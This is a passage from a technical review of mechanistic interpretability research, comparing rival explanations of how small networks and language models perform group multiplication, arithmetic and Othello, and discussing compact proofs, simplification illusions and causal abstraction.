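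The five people who wrote the earlier paper also wrote this one, so it isn't an independent check. The difference between 0.17 and 0.85 that Zhong and colleagues measured also remains. Even so, the case for two separate algorithms is now much weaker. The test with the downloaded network is persuasive because the two explanations predicted different shapes for the same neurons, and the neurons had the shape that the Clock explanation had ruled out.

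### Two explanations of permutation networks

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing one rearrangement after another has the same effect as a single rearrangement, and researchers have trained networks to output that rearrangement for each of the 14,400 ordered pairs. The 120 rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group, and so do the numbers modulo 59 under addition.

Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained these networks by representations of the group. A representation assigns each rearrangement x a matrix ρ(x), so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one rearrangement after the other. (For modular addition, the matrices are rotations.) On this account, the network converts x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer z the score

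trace of ρ(x) ρ(y) ρ(z)⁻¹,

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The right answer has the highest score. As evidence, Chughtai and colleagues pointed out that the weights of each neuron are combinations of the entries of one irreducible representation, meaning one that can't be split into smaller ones.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same setup but reached a different conclusion. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, such as the 24 rearrangements that leave the first object where it is. Its cosets are shifted copies of it, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to the fourth place. Each neuron has such a coset for which its two inputs cancel out. Otherwise, the neuron activates and lowers the scores of that coset's members relative to the rest.

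Suppose one rearrangement moves an object from the first place to the third, and the next moves it from the third to the fourth. The neurons for "first to fourth" stay inactive. The neurons for the four wrong destinations, such as "first to second", become active and together count against 96 of the 120 candidates. The neurons for the other four objects work the same way, so the right answer is the only candidate that no active neuron counts against.

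Stander and colleagues also found that the weights concentrate on particular representations, but they considered this a side effect of the cosets. They found no sign that the network stores or multiplies the matrices.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart by looking at the network's answers. In the simplest case, the matrices just permute five coordinates. The trace then counts the objects that the true result and the candidate z send to the same place, which equals the number of these cosets that contain both. Under either account, the right answer scores 5, and a candidate that swaps two objects by mistake scores 3. The irreducible version of these matrices subtracts 1 from every score, which doesn't change the order. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link between shared cosets and traces.

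### Tests that could not decide

Stander and colleagues also intervened on the network, and the results agreed with their explanation. Wu and colleagues then repeated these interventions on networks trained on addition modulo 53. These networks can't use exact cosets, because 53 is prime and the group's only subgroups are the whole group and zero by itself.

| Intervention | Permutations: accuracy | Addition modulo 53: accuracy |
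|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

All the effects went in the same direction in both kinds of network. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but the results were only weak evidence for it, because a network that works differently produces them too. For example, replacing ReLU with the absolute value also helps in the mechanism that Wu and colleagues later found. ReLU(u) equals u/2 + |u|/2, and in that mechanism the u/2 terms cancel when the network sums over its neurons, so the replacement doubles the useful part.

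### The structure both accounts had missed

Wu and colleagues noticed that the matrices permute a small set of vectors. With four objects, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and every rearrangement of the objects rotates or reflects the tetrahedron onto itself. With five objects, the simplest set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

Each neuron belongs to a pair of these vectors, b and b′. All the neurons in one such circuit also share another vector, a. The weight that connects an input x to the neuron is approximately

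b · ρ(x)a.

This is a combination of the entries of ρ(x), as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It also depends only on which of the five vectors the inverse of x turns b into, so the 24 rearrangements that give the same vector share a value. These sets of 24 are the cosets that Stander and colleagues had observed. Both teams were right about individual neurons, and Wu and colleagues prove that a set of weights has this form exactly when it has both properties.

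What neither explanation specified was how the neurons work together. There is a neuron, or several that act as one, for each of the 25 pairs of vectors, and together they give candidate z the score

−Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU[b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′].

By relabelling the vectors, we can rewrite this as

−Σ (b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′) × ReLU[a · (b − b′)].

The score therefore depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which measures how the candidate differs from the right answer. For the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the rearrangement that changes nothing. The first factor is then largest when b = b′, but the ReLU is zero for those pairs, so the right answer avoids the largest penalties. For a wrong answer, the first factor can be large for pairs with b ≠ b′, where the penalty counts.

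This also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of this group more often than another, which had been puzzling because both use matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the first needs a set of five vectors and therefore 25 neurons, while the second needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. How often networks learn each of the group's representations follows the order of these set sizes, not the order of the matrix sizes.

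### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a compact proof, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The proof establishes a lower bound on a network's accuracy, such as "at least 95% of the answers are right". Most of the proof is a calculation on the network's weights, and its length is measured by the number of steps in that calculation. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing which cases don't need separate checks. A wrong explanation usually gives a low bound, but never one above the network's true accuracy.

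A brute-force proof of a network's accuracy runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. Its bound is exact, but the proof is very long and, like a lookup table, requires no understanding of the network. At the other extreme, a trivial proof establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which needs no calculation. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than brute force but still gives a useful bound.

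Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single attention head, which attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one and then copies what it attends to. There are 64⁴, or almost 17 million, possible inputs.

To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues first showed that it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. For the input 5, 20, 61, 12, they check inputs made up of 61, 12 and 5, and inputs made up of 61, 12 and 20. If the network gets all of these right, it also gets the original input right. They then shortened the proof further by using more of their explanation. For instance, the head hardly attends to numbers well below the maximum, so they could treat every such number as if it were the worst one.

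| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers treated alike, and other shortcuts | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. Shortening the proof further weakens the bound much more. When a proof replaced the attention scores with a simple approximation, the bound was better for networks that the approximation fitted more closely. This suggests that the bound partly measures how faithful the explanation is. Gross and colleagues also failed to shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they suspect this is partly because they don't understand how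 the network copies.

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", which replaces the unexplained parts of a network with whatever would do the most damage. A proof is therefore a harder test than ordinary ablation, but its result also depends on how skilfully someone writes it. In the third proof in the table, for example, they separate the average of one quantity from its variation before assuming the worst. Without this algebraic trick, the guarantee is only 34.9% for the same network and explanation.

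### What the proofs showed about permutations

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the rearrangements of five objects and wrote a proof based on each explanation. The coset proof guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. The proof based on sets of vectors guaranteed 50.4% on average and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It can be fast because it needs to check only one input on an idealised network that follows the formula exactly, where the margin between the right answer and the runner-up is the same for every input. The rest of the proof bounds how far the real network can differ from the idealised one.

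The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 didn't fit the explanation. In some, the vector a varied between neurons. These networks also had larger weights and a larger prediction error, so training may have reached a worse solution. In others, some of the pairs of vectors had no neuron. For the remaining 55 networks, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

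All 100 networks had the properties that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had described. Their observations are more general than the new explanation but less informative about each network. A researcher who wanted one account of all 100 would have to use the weaker observations or describe several kinds of networks.

The failure of the coset proof doesn't refute the coset explanation. The explanation leaves many weights unspecified, so Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about them in the proof. The explanation also leaves out the network's bias terms (constants added to the scores). They trained networks without bias terms but still got no useful guarantee. They acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary.

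Proofs and interventions complement each other. A failed intervention can be strong evidence against an explanation, but a successful one may mean little if a rival explanation predicts the same result. A short proof with a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low guarantee may only reflect a clumsy proof. Proofs also take length into account, which interventions don't. Even when a bound is tight, another explanation might give a shorter proof.

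### Errors without structure

Every explanation of a trained network is slightly off, and a proof has to allow for all the errors. If there are 10,000 errors, each 0.01 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, they will mostly cancel and leave a total of about 1. But if the signs are unknown, a proof must allow for a total of 100. In a network with many layers, each layer can also amplify the errors of the one before, so the worst case grows much faster than the actual error.

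Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one layer. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation of the product is quite accurate. Approximating each matrix separately would have saved more computation, but the worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They call such errors "structureless" because they know of no pattern that would explain why the errors cancel. They suspect that these errors often have no short explanation that people could understand. In that case, the proof has to either calculate the errors in full, which makes it long, or assume the worst case.

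Wu and colleagues avoided most of the problem by calculating the activations of both the real and the idealised network for every pair of inputs. They then had to assume the worst only about how the remaining differences affect the scores. This is practical for 14,400 pairs and one hidden layer, but not for every text a language model might receive. For addition, Yip and colleagues used the link with integration to bound a network's error in time proportional to its number of parameters, but their network was also small.

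For larger networks, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of the kind that the Alignment Research Center studies. In the example with 10,000 errors, such an estimate would give a total error of about 1 instead of 100, but it would no longer be a guarantee.

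## When is a collection of special rules the right explanation?

Each network in these disputes had learned a single operation, so it was reasonable to look for a single method. Language models, however, learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else. Researchers have given three different descriptions of how these models add, one of which consists of thousands of narrow rules.

### Thousands of narrow rules

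In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find the circuit, they replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on another prompt and measured how much the answer changed. A few attention heads (six for addition) copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLP layers compute the answer. The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, on a scale where the whole model scores 1.

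In each of the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons were enough, or 1.5% of the layer. This makes 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each neuron responds to pairs of numbers up to 300, and most of the plots showed a simple pattern. They call these patterns heuristics. A heuristic rule, in this sense, is a narrow rule that helps on some inputs only. (ARC's heuristic estimates are something else.)

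| Kind of rule | Example of when the neuron responds |
|---|---|
| Range | the answer lies between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | the first number is even |
| Digit pattern | a number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical numbers | both numbers are the same |
| Several answers (division only) | the answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

Each rule that applies to a prompt slightly raises the right answer's logit, either directly or through later layers. The rule may also raise the logits of other numbers, but the right answer usually ends up with the highest total.

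Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons with rules by comparing the k prompts a rule covers with the k prompts on which a neuron contributed most. They counted the neuron as following the rule if at least 60% of the prompts in the two sets were the same. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons followed at least one rule. Silencing all the neurons of one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by 29 points on average, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less.

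The remaining 9% of neurons had no recognisable pattern, and many of the others failed to respond to some prompts that their rule covers. People defined the kinds of rules by looking at plots, so the method finds only patterns that someone thought of. The faithfulness score of 0.96 is for the circuit's components. It doesn't measure how well the model would do if its neurons followed the written rules exactly.

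### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, and Llama3.1-8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, a simple formula approximates the activations for a number a:

helix(a) = C × [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

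The matrix C turns the nine entries in brackets into a pattern of activations. The entry a grows steadily with the number. Each value of T adds a circle on which positions repeat every T numbers, so the circle with T = 10 represents the last digit, and the one with T = 2 shows whether the number is even.

To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's activations with helix(a). At the best layer, this raised the logit of a + b by 7.21. The real activations for a raised it by 8.34, so the helix preserved 86% of the effect. The nine directions that capture the most variation in the activations raised it by only 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect.

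Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model then adds by rotation, as in the Clock. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons are enough to get 80% of the prompts right. When they replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted sums of helix terms, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance.

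Circles may help because a straight line isn't precise enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997. Adding along this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to about 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% of them right.

The main gap is in the addition step, where the Clock requires multiplying coordinates of the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this multiplication in the model. The helix for a + b also fitted Llama3.1-8B less well, and they think this model likely uses modified algorithms. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix preserved less of the effect than the nine general directions did, so it probably leaves out something the model uses for these tasks.

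### An estimate and a last digit

Also in 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each write to several layers, and drew an attribution graph.

This graph has two parallel paths. One combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to produce an estimate near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers contain exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate can be several units off and still lead to the right answer. Here, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct sum.

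The researchers checked that the paths are separate. When they suppressed the rough-size features of the two inputs, the estimate weakened but the last-digit path did not. When they suppressed the feature for "6 and 9", the model's predictions spread over a range of about five numbers. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the standard method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens instead of these paths.

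The last-digit path seems to contain part of the table of 100 sums modulo 10. The researchers call features like the one for "6 and 9" lookup table features, because each one stores the result for a particular combination. A list of special cases may therefore be the right description of this part of the task. The list is short, since 100 combinations of last digits cover all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

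Anthropic's researchers don't give a single figure for how much of Haiku's addition the two paths explain. Over general text, their dictionary of 30 million features left a reconstruction error of about 22%. The researchers also leave open how the model detects that a text requires addition.

### Do the accounts conflict?

All three accounts have a rough part and a precise part. The rough parts are Nikankin and colleagues' range rules, the helix's straight line, and Haiku's estimate, which all track the size of the answer. The precise parts are Nikankin and colleagues' rules about remainders and digits, the helix's smaller circles, and Haiku's last-digit path. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could get this range from the helix.

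The accounts therefore partly describe different levels. The helix describes how the model represents numbers, while the rules describe what single neurons do with them. Anthropic's researchers similarly regard their two paths as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock. But they also found features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, and periodic terms can't describe those features.

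The Pizza is an example of a general formula that can look like a list of narrow patterns. The formula appears only when we add up the outputs of many neurons, so someone who classified the neurons one at a time might also have reported a collection of rules.

The helix shortens the description of the inputs and the answer, but not the explanation as a whole. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for a neuron has 27 adjustable numbers, and they fitted it to each of 4,587 neurons. That makes about 124,000 numbers for a task with 10,000 possible sums. Until someone explains how the neurons work together, the description of the steps between the inputs and the answer is as long as a list of rules.

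That part is also where the accounts disagree. If the model uses the Clock, one computation produces every sum, whereas if it uses a collection of heuristic rules, many neurons contribute separately to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues' ablations can't distinguish between these accounts, because neurons that respond to answers near 158 would matter for "226 − 68" on either one. The evidence for the helix can't distinguish between them either, because separate rules could read their inputs from one helix and write their outputs to another.

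The answer may also differ between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when models are trained on addition from scratch, the way text is divided into tokens determines whether circular representations appear. If the answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000, which leads to circular representations. If the answer is one token, several strategies work, and the resulting representation depends on the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. Both Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied numbers that fit in one token, so different models may well have learned different methods. According to its title, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama uses base-10 addition even to reason about cyclic concepts. If so, a model won't necessarily use clock arithmetic for a cyclic task.

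### How a board became simple

Researchers can test such questions more easily on a board game, where they know the complete rules and every position. Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves alone. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The enclosed discs then change colour, so the disc on a square can change colour many times during a game.

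Li and colleagues, who introduced the network in 2022, used probes to look for the board in its activations. They could determine whether a square was black, white or empty with a nonlinear probe but not with a linear one, so the network seemed to store the board in a complicated form.

In 2023, Nanda and other colleagues found that a linear probe works almost perfectly if it looks for "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the player about to move. To see why the earlier labels caused trouble, let m be 1 for a disc of mine and −1 for one of yours, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then

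colour = t × m,

with 1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose we try to replace this product with a weighted sum, as in a linear probe: w₁m + w₂t + w₃. For the two combinations that mean black, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the two results add up to 2w₃. For the two that mean white, they also add up to 2w₃. So the sum can't be positive for both black cases and negative for both white ones. The apparent complexity came from the researchers' labels, and it disappeared when they described the board from the mover's point of view.

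Later work supports the claim that the network represents the board. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, edited the network's activations along directions that linear probes had found. Almost all the moves the network then gave were legal on the edited board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven other language models or versions of them on Othello and concluded that they also learn the layout of the board. But probes can find a board that the network doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a one-layer network contains the board in linear form, but only deeper networks use it to choose moves.

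### How the network works out the board

A network can compute a simple representation in a complicated way. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 forum post by jylin, JackS, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, describes how OthelloGPT computes the board. One neuron in an early layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if someone has just played on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It applies this rule only at this place on the board. An earlier neuron blocks it when B4 is empty, but it still responds by mistake when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct the result.

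Choosing legal moves seems to work in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. jylin and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to patterns for a single square and scored them by F1, which is 1 if a neuron detects every case with no false positives. Neurons in three of the middle layers with an F1 above 0.99 covered 75% of the patterns, or 91% under a looser standard. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) continues this work, using decision trees to find such neurons automatically.

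jylin and colleagues can't rule out that the network also has a short general algorithm. But the short algorithm that people would use may not fit into this network. A person updates the board after every move, which means that the board after move 30 depends on the board after move 29, and so on. A transformer can't do this for a long game. When it computes the current board in a given layer, it can use only what earlier layers found out about previous moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers. A reader made this point in the comments on the post, adding that the network has to rely on information about earlier positions that is only partly worked out. Another commenter found it plausible that the rules are close to the best solution this architecture allows.

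If that is correct, a long list of rules is the right explanation of how Othello-GPT computes its board. The rules of Othello are a short description of the game, but a program that follows them step by step would not describe this network well. The network is also much larger than the task seems to require, as jylin and colleagues point out, so a smaller one might have had to find a more compact method.

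### Success on unfamiliar inputs

Almost any network can be described as a collection of special rules if the collection can be arbitrarily large. Narrow rules are also easier to notice than a mechanism spread over thousands of neurons. Finding such rules is therefore weak evidence that nothing more general exists, and researchers need tests on which a collection of special rules and a general rule would give different results.

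The most obvious test is whether the network is accurate on inputs outside its training data. This test showed that a stored table couldn't fully explain the network that adds modulo 113. But Othello-GPT also does well on games outside its training data, even though it seems to rely on a patchwork of special rules. The move it ranks highest is illegal only about 0.01% of the time. Its rules work in new games because they concern small parts of the board, where the same patterns recur. Success on new inputs therefore rules out a table of training examples, but not a patchwork whose rules are broad enough.

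Inputs of a different kind, such as larger numbers, are a harder test, but a model that uses a general method might fail it too. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiment, which used numbers below 100, but only 23% in Nikankin and colleagues', which used numbers up to 300. GPT-J may rely on special rules that don't cover larger numbers. But the prompts also differed, because Kantamneni and Tegmark had added an instruction that helped considerably. And GPT-J seems to represent numbers from 100 upwards differently, so even a perfect adder might fail because it gets its inputs in an unfamiliar form.

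### The pattern of errors

If a model relies on a patchwork of special rules, it should fail on prompts that its rules don't cover. Nikankin and colleagues tested this on 50 prompts that Llama3-8B had answered correctly and 50 that it had answered wrongly. On average, more rule-following neurons applied to the wrongly answered prompts, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. So the errors didn't come from gaps in the list of rules, which is weak evidence against the simplest version of the patchwork account.

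Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 46% are exactly 10 too low and 28% are exactly 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model failed to carry, but a better explanation is that its final scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly. If failing to carry were the cause, the answers that were 10 too low should have occurred mostly when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they did not.

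This suggests that one part of the model handles the last digit for all sums. It doesn't show that the model adds by rotation, because Haiku's two paths would produce the same errors if the estimate were too far off. So errors can reveal a shared part without showing whether the whole mechanism is general.

A network trained only on addition can do better. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) verified a transformer that adds multi-digit numbers, including the rare cases where a collection of special rules would be most likely to fail. For Othello-GPT, jylin and colleagues suggest that the few illegal moves may come from rare positions that its rules handle badly, but they did not check this.

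### One intervention for every case

If one mechanism produces all the answers, a single intervention on it should affect all of them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) applies this test to small models trained on modular addition and subtraction. For addition, the researchers looked for patterns in the MLP activations that vary with a + b, and kept only the average and five such patterns. These were both sufficient and necessary for the model's solution. The patterns depend on the sum rather than on each number separately, so the test applies to a stage after the model has combined the two numbers.

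In Othello-GPT, ablating a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move it supports by 1.5% on average, but changed the probabilities of other moves by only 0.03%. We would expect this if the model used separate rules.

For language models, the result depends on where researchers intervene. Removing the helix from GPT-J's activations for the first number harms addition about as much as removing those activations completely. But removing the helix would also harm addition if GPT-J used a collection of rules, because every rule that concerns the first number would lose its input. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to intervene on the step that combines the two helices, which nobody has isolated.

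### Parts that turn up again

A part that memorised one example should be useful only for that example. Haiku's feature for "6 and 9" is active in many other texts. In one, the model continues a table of astronomical observations. In another, it predicts the year in a citation of a journal's volume 36. The journal first appeared in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 and 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9.

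This feature is an entry in a lookup table, but the model can use it in any kind of text whenever two numbers end in 6 and 9. A list of special cases can therefore be the right explanation of how the model finds a last digit, while a general explanation describes how the model uses the list.

Nikankin and colleagues found less sharing between operations. A neuron that detects even numbers can be useful for both addition and subtraction, but on average, only 54% of the neurons important for at least one of two operations were important for both.

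In Othello-GPT, the neuron that responds to a move on A4 doesn't apply its rule anywhere else. It would be worth checking whether other neurons contain shifted copies of the same rule. If they do, we could state the rule once and list where it applies, as with the rotated curve detectors in InceptionV1.

### Does the list keep growing?

More training examples lengthen a memorised table but not a general rule. A collection of special rules should grow at first and then level off. In Othello, the full list of patterns that make a move legal has 1,036 entries, however many games we look at. That is far shorter than a table of positions and far longer than the one-sentence rule that people use.

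For arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to step 143,000. The rule-following neurons of the finished model appeared gradually. At each stage, the ones that already existed accounted for an average of 79% of what all such neurons contributed. Silencing 25 of the relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so they found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier adder or were giving way to a new one. This fits a list of rules that gradually becomes stable, but we would expect a model to grow more like its final version during training whatever mechanism it uses.

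Counting the rules for numbers up to 100, then up to 200, and so on, would be more informative. If the model gets most of its answers from separate range rules, it should need more of them as the range of possible answers grows. If it adds on a helix, a larger range should require at most one more circle.

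## How can a simple explanation be wrong?

Suppose a researcher tests the modulo-10 addition network only on digits from 0 to 4. No sum is larger than 8, so the explanation "the network adds the two digits" fits all 25 pairs. It is also shorter than the correct rule, which is to add the digits and keep only the last digit of the sum. The shorter explanation is wrong for 45 of the other 75 pairs of digits, but more tests on digits from 0 to 4 would not reveal this.

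### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before they interpret it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether networks simplified in this way still behave like the originals.

They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 kinds of brackets, nested up to ten deep, and tested how well the networks predicted closing brackets. The networks seemed to use a method that people had also written by hand. In this method, the first layer computes each bracket's nesting depth, and the second attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket at the current depth.

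Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's 32-dimensional queries and keys by keeping only the strongest dimensions. With four dimensions, the simplified network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still right almost every time, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's. A version with eight dimensions did badly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

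The strongest dimensions mainly showed whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. That helps find the right bracket in simple strings, but it can't distinguish a depth of 9 from a depth of 11. The finer information was in directions that varied little on familiar strings, so the simplification removed it.

Another simplification made the opposite error, making the original network look more accurate than it was. In this version, the second layer gave all its attention to the highest-scoring bracket instead of spreading it. The simplified network matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where the original got about 75% right and the simplified network did slightly better.

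Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer networks that they had trained to predict the next character in Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and then tested the networks on other programming languages. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same piece of code. When they simplified one head that seemed to be an induction head, 75% of these predictions stayed the same in Java, but as few as 61% did in a new language. But Java code with deeper nesting caused no noticeable gap.

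These networks were small, but later work has found the same weakness in circuits from larger models. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made several variants of four tasks, such as by changing the sentence structure. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, in three models with up to eight billion parameters. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each circuit also worked on the other variant. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

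One of the tasks lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuits for continuing a repeated sequence, however, always carried over.

Drift doesn't mean that a longer explanation would be safer. A table of the 25 familiar sums doesn't cover the other 75. Faithfulness scores can also favour the worse of two circuits of equal size. Geng and colleagues found that, in one setting with circuits from an automated method, the favoured circuit in such pairs did an average of 11.75 percentage points worse on held-out examples.

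The natural remedy is to stress-test explanations on new kinds of input, as *Position* (2026) recommends. For small networks, a compact proof goes further, because its guarantee covers every possible input. Some published circuits still fall short of stricter tests. For example, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that its small circuits are not fully faithful under "causal scrubbing". This test requires the result to stay the same when a part that supposedly doesn't matter takes any value it has on other training texts.

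Researchers can sometimes predict behaviour on new inputs from what they see on familiar ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also correctly nested, so a network could learn either to count brackets or to check the nesting. The two rules give different answers for "())(", which has two of each bracket but is not correctly nested.

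All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of strings, but they followed different rules on strings like this one. Some had attention heads that picked out the places in familiar strings where there had been more closing brackets than opening ones so far. Those networks usually checked the nesting on new strings too.

However, Li and colleagues found by ablation that some of these heads worked against the nesting rule. The effect of an ablation on familiar strings was also only weakly related to its effect on new ones. An explanation that passes ablation tests on familiar inputs may therefore fail on new ones.

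### Complexity hidden in the translation

A simple explanation can also pass its tests because the complexity has moved into the testing method. This can happen with causal abstraction, a framework in which a simpler model explains a network if interventions on the two have matching effects.

In the schoolbook method of addition, we carry 1 when adding 27 + 64, because the ones add up to more than 9, and get 91. If the carry were 0, the method would give 81. If a network uses this method, some part of its activations should hold the carry. Copying that part from its run on 18 + 11, where the carry is 0, into its run on 27 + 64 should then change its answer to 81. The share of such swaps that give the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy, or match rate for short.

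The carry is unlikely to have a neuron to itself, so researchers need a way to translate between activations and the variables of the simpler model. They use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which should hold the carry. If h is the list of activations for 27 + 64 and h′ the list for 18 + 11, the swap is

new h = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the carry coordinates taken from φ(h′)).

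Researchers train φ so that as many swaps as possible succeed. They usually allow only rotations or other linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it. Their proof needs some fairly mild assumptions, including that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has activations that lead to each possible answer. Roughly speaking, φ can then identify each input and compute what the algorithm would do with it, so the network only has to keep the inputs distinct. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can produce activations that make the network give the required answer.

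Their experiments show that training can find such maps, even for networks that can't do the task. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or second person named is the giver. With a small neural network as φ, the match rate was 100% for language models with random weights. The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

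On a yes-or-no task about whether vectors are equal, the match rate for random networks exceeded 80%, while guessing would give about 50%.

Another experiment bears directly on the preference for short explanations. The formula

(A and B) or (B and C)

always gives the same result as the shorter formula

B and (A or C).

Sutter and colleagues trained a network to store the two intermediate results of the longer formula in its second layer. With a linear map, the match rate at that layer was perfect for the longer formula and about 75% for the shorter one. With a nonlinear map, the difference almost disappeared, so a researcher who preferred the shorter formula could have seemed to confirm it in a network trained to use the longer one.

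### Counting the length of the map

If the map can do the algorithm's work, it has to count as part of the explanation. The total length is then

length of the algorithm + length of the map + cost of the remaining errors.

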